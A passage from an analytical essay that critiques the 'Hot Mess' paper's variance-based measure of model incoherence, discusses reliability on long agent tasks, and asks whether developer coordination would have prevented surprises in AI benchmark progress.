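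*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out a serious limitation of the measure, which is that the share of error from variance can rise while both kinds of error fall. Suppose a model's squared bias drops from 0.36 to 0.01 and its variance drops from 0.36 to 0.04. Its total error falls from 0.72 to 0.05, but the share from variance rises from 50 to 80 per cent. By this measure the model has become more incoherent, even though it is far more dependable, and a program that always gave the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent.

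The critique also argues that the results for model size are mixed at best. For Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. A reply from the paper's side conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for advanced AI. The paper measures only whether a model's errors are consistent across repeated attempts, not how well its skills and actions fit together in pursuit of a goal, which is the usual meaning of coherence.

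The finding about length is more useful to people who rely on these systems, because one success on a long task is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. Repeating a task helps, but it is often impossible once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. All the main models in the study date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the variance of current systems may be quite different.

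### Whether coordination would have prevented the surprises

Nearly all these surprises could have happened with only one developer. If one company built every model, a model's results could still vary between attempts, success on a 50-step task would rise just as suddenly, and forecasters could misjudge progress in cybersecurity just as easily.

The aggregate trend doesn't seem to depend on having many developers, since OpenAI's releases alone are enough to reproduce it. OpenAI set ten of the 13 records behind Epoch AI's faster trend. Its models' scores rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 161.7 in April 2026, or nearly 16 points a year. The same calculation for all 13 record holders gives about 15. Competition may have pushed OpenAI to work faster or release sooner, so this doesn't establish what a monopolist would have done.

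The ARC-AGI-3 scores come closest to a failure of coordination, since OpenAI and ARC Prize chose different settings. But OpenAI is a developer, while ARC Prize is a tester that deliberately chose a plain harness so it could compare companies fairly. A large company could have been just as puzzled by its own results if its research and product teams had used different settings.

A surprise that did depend on the lack of coordination would look more like the engineer's bridge rankings. Her three tools might do something together that none of the sellers had tested, because each seller tested only its own product. A company that sold all three could make the same mistake, but it could also test the combination before releasing it. Three firms that have never spoken would first have to learn that someone was using their products together.
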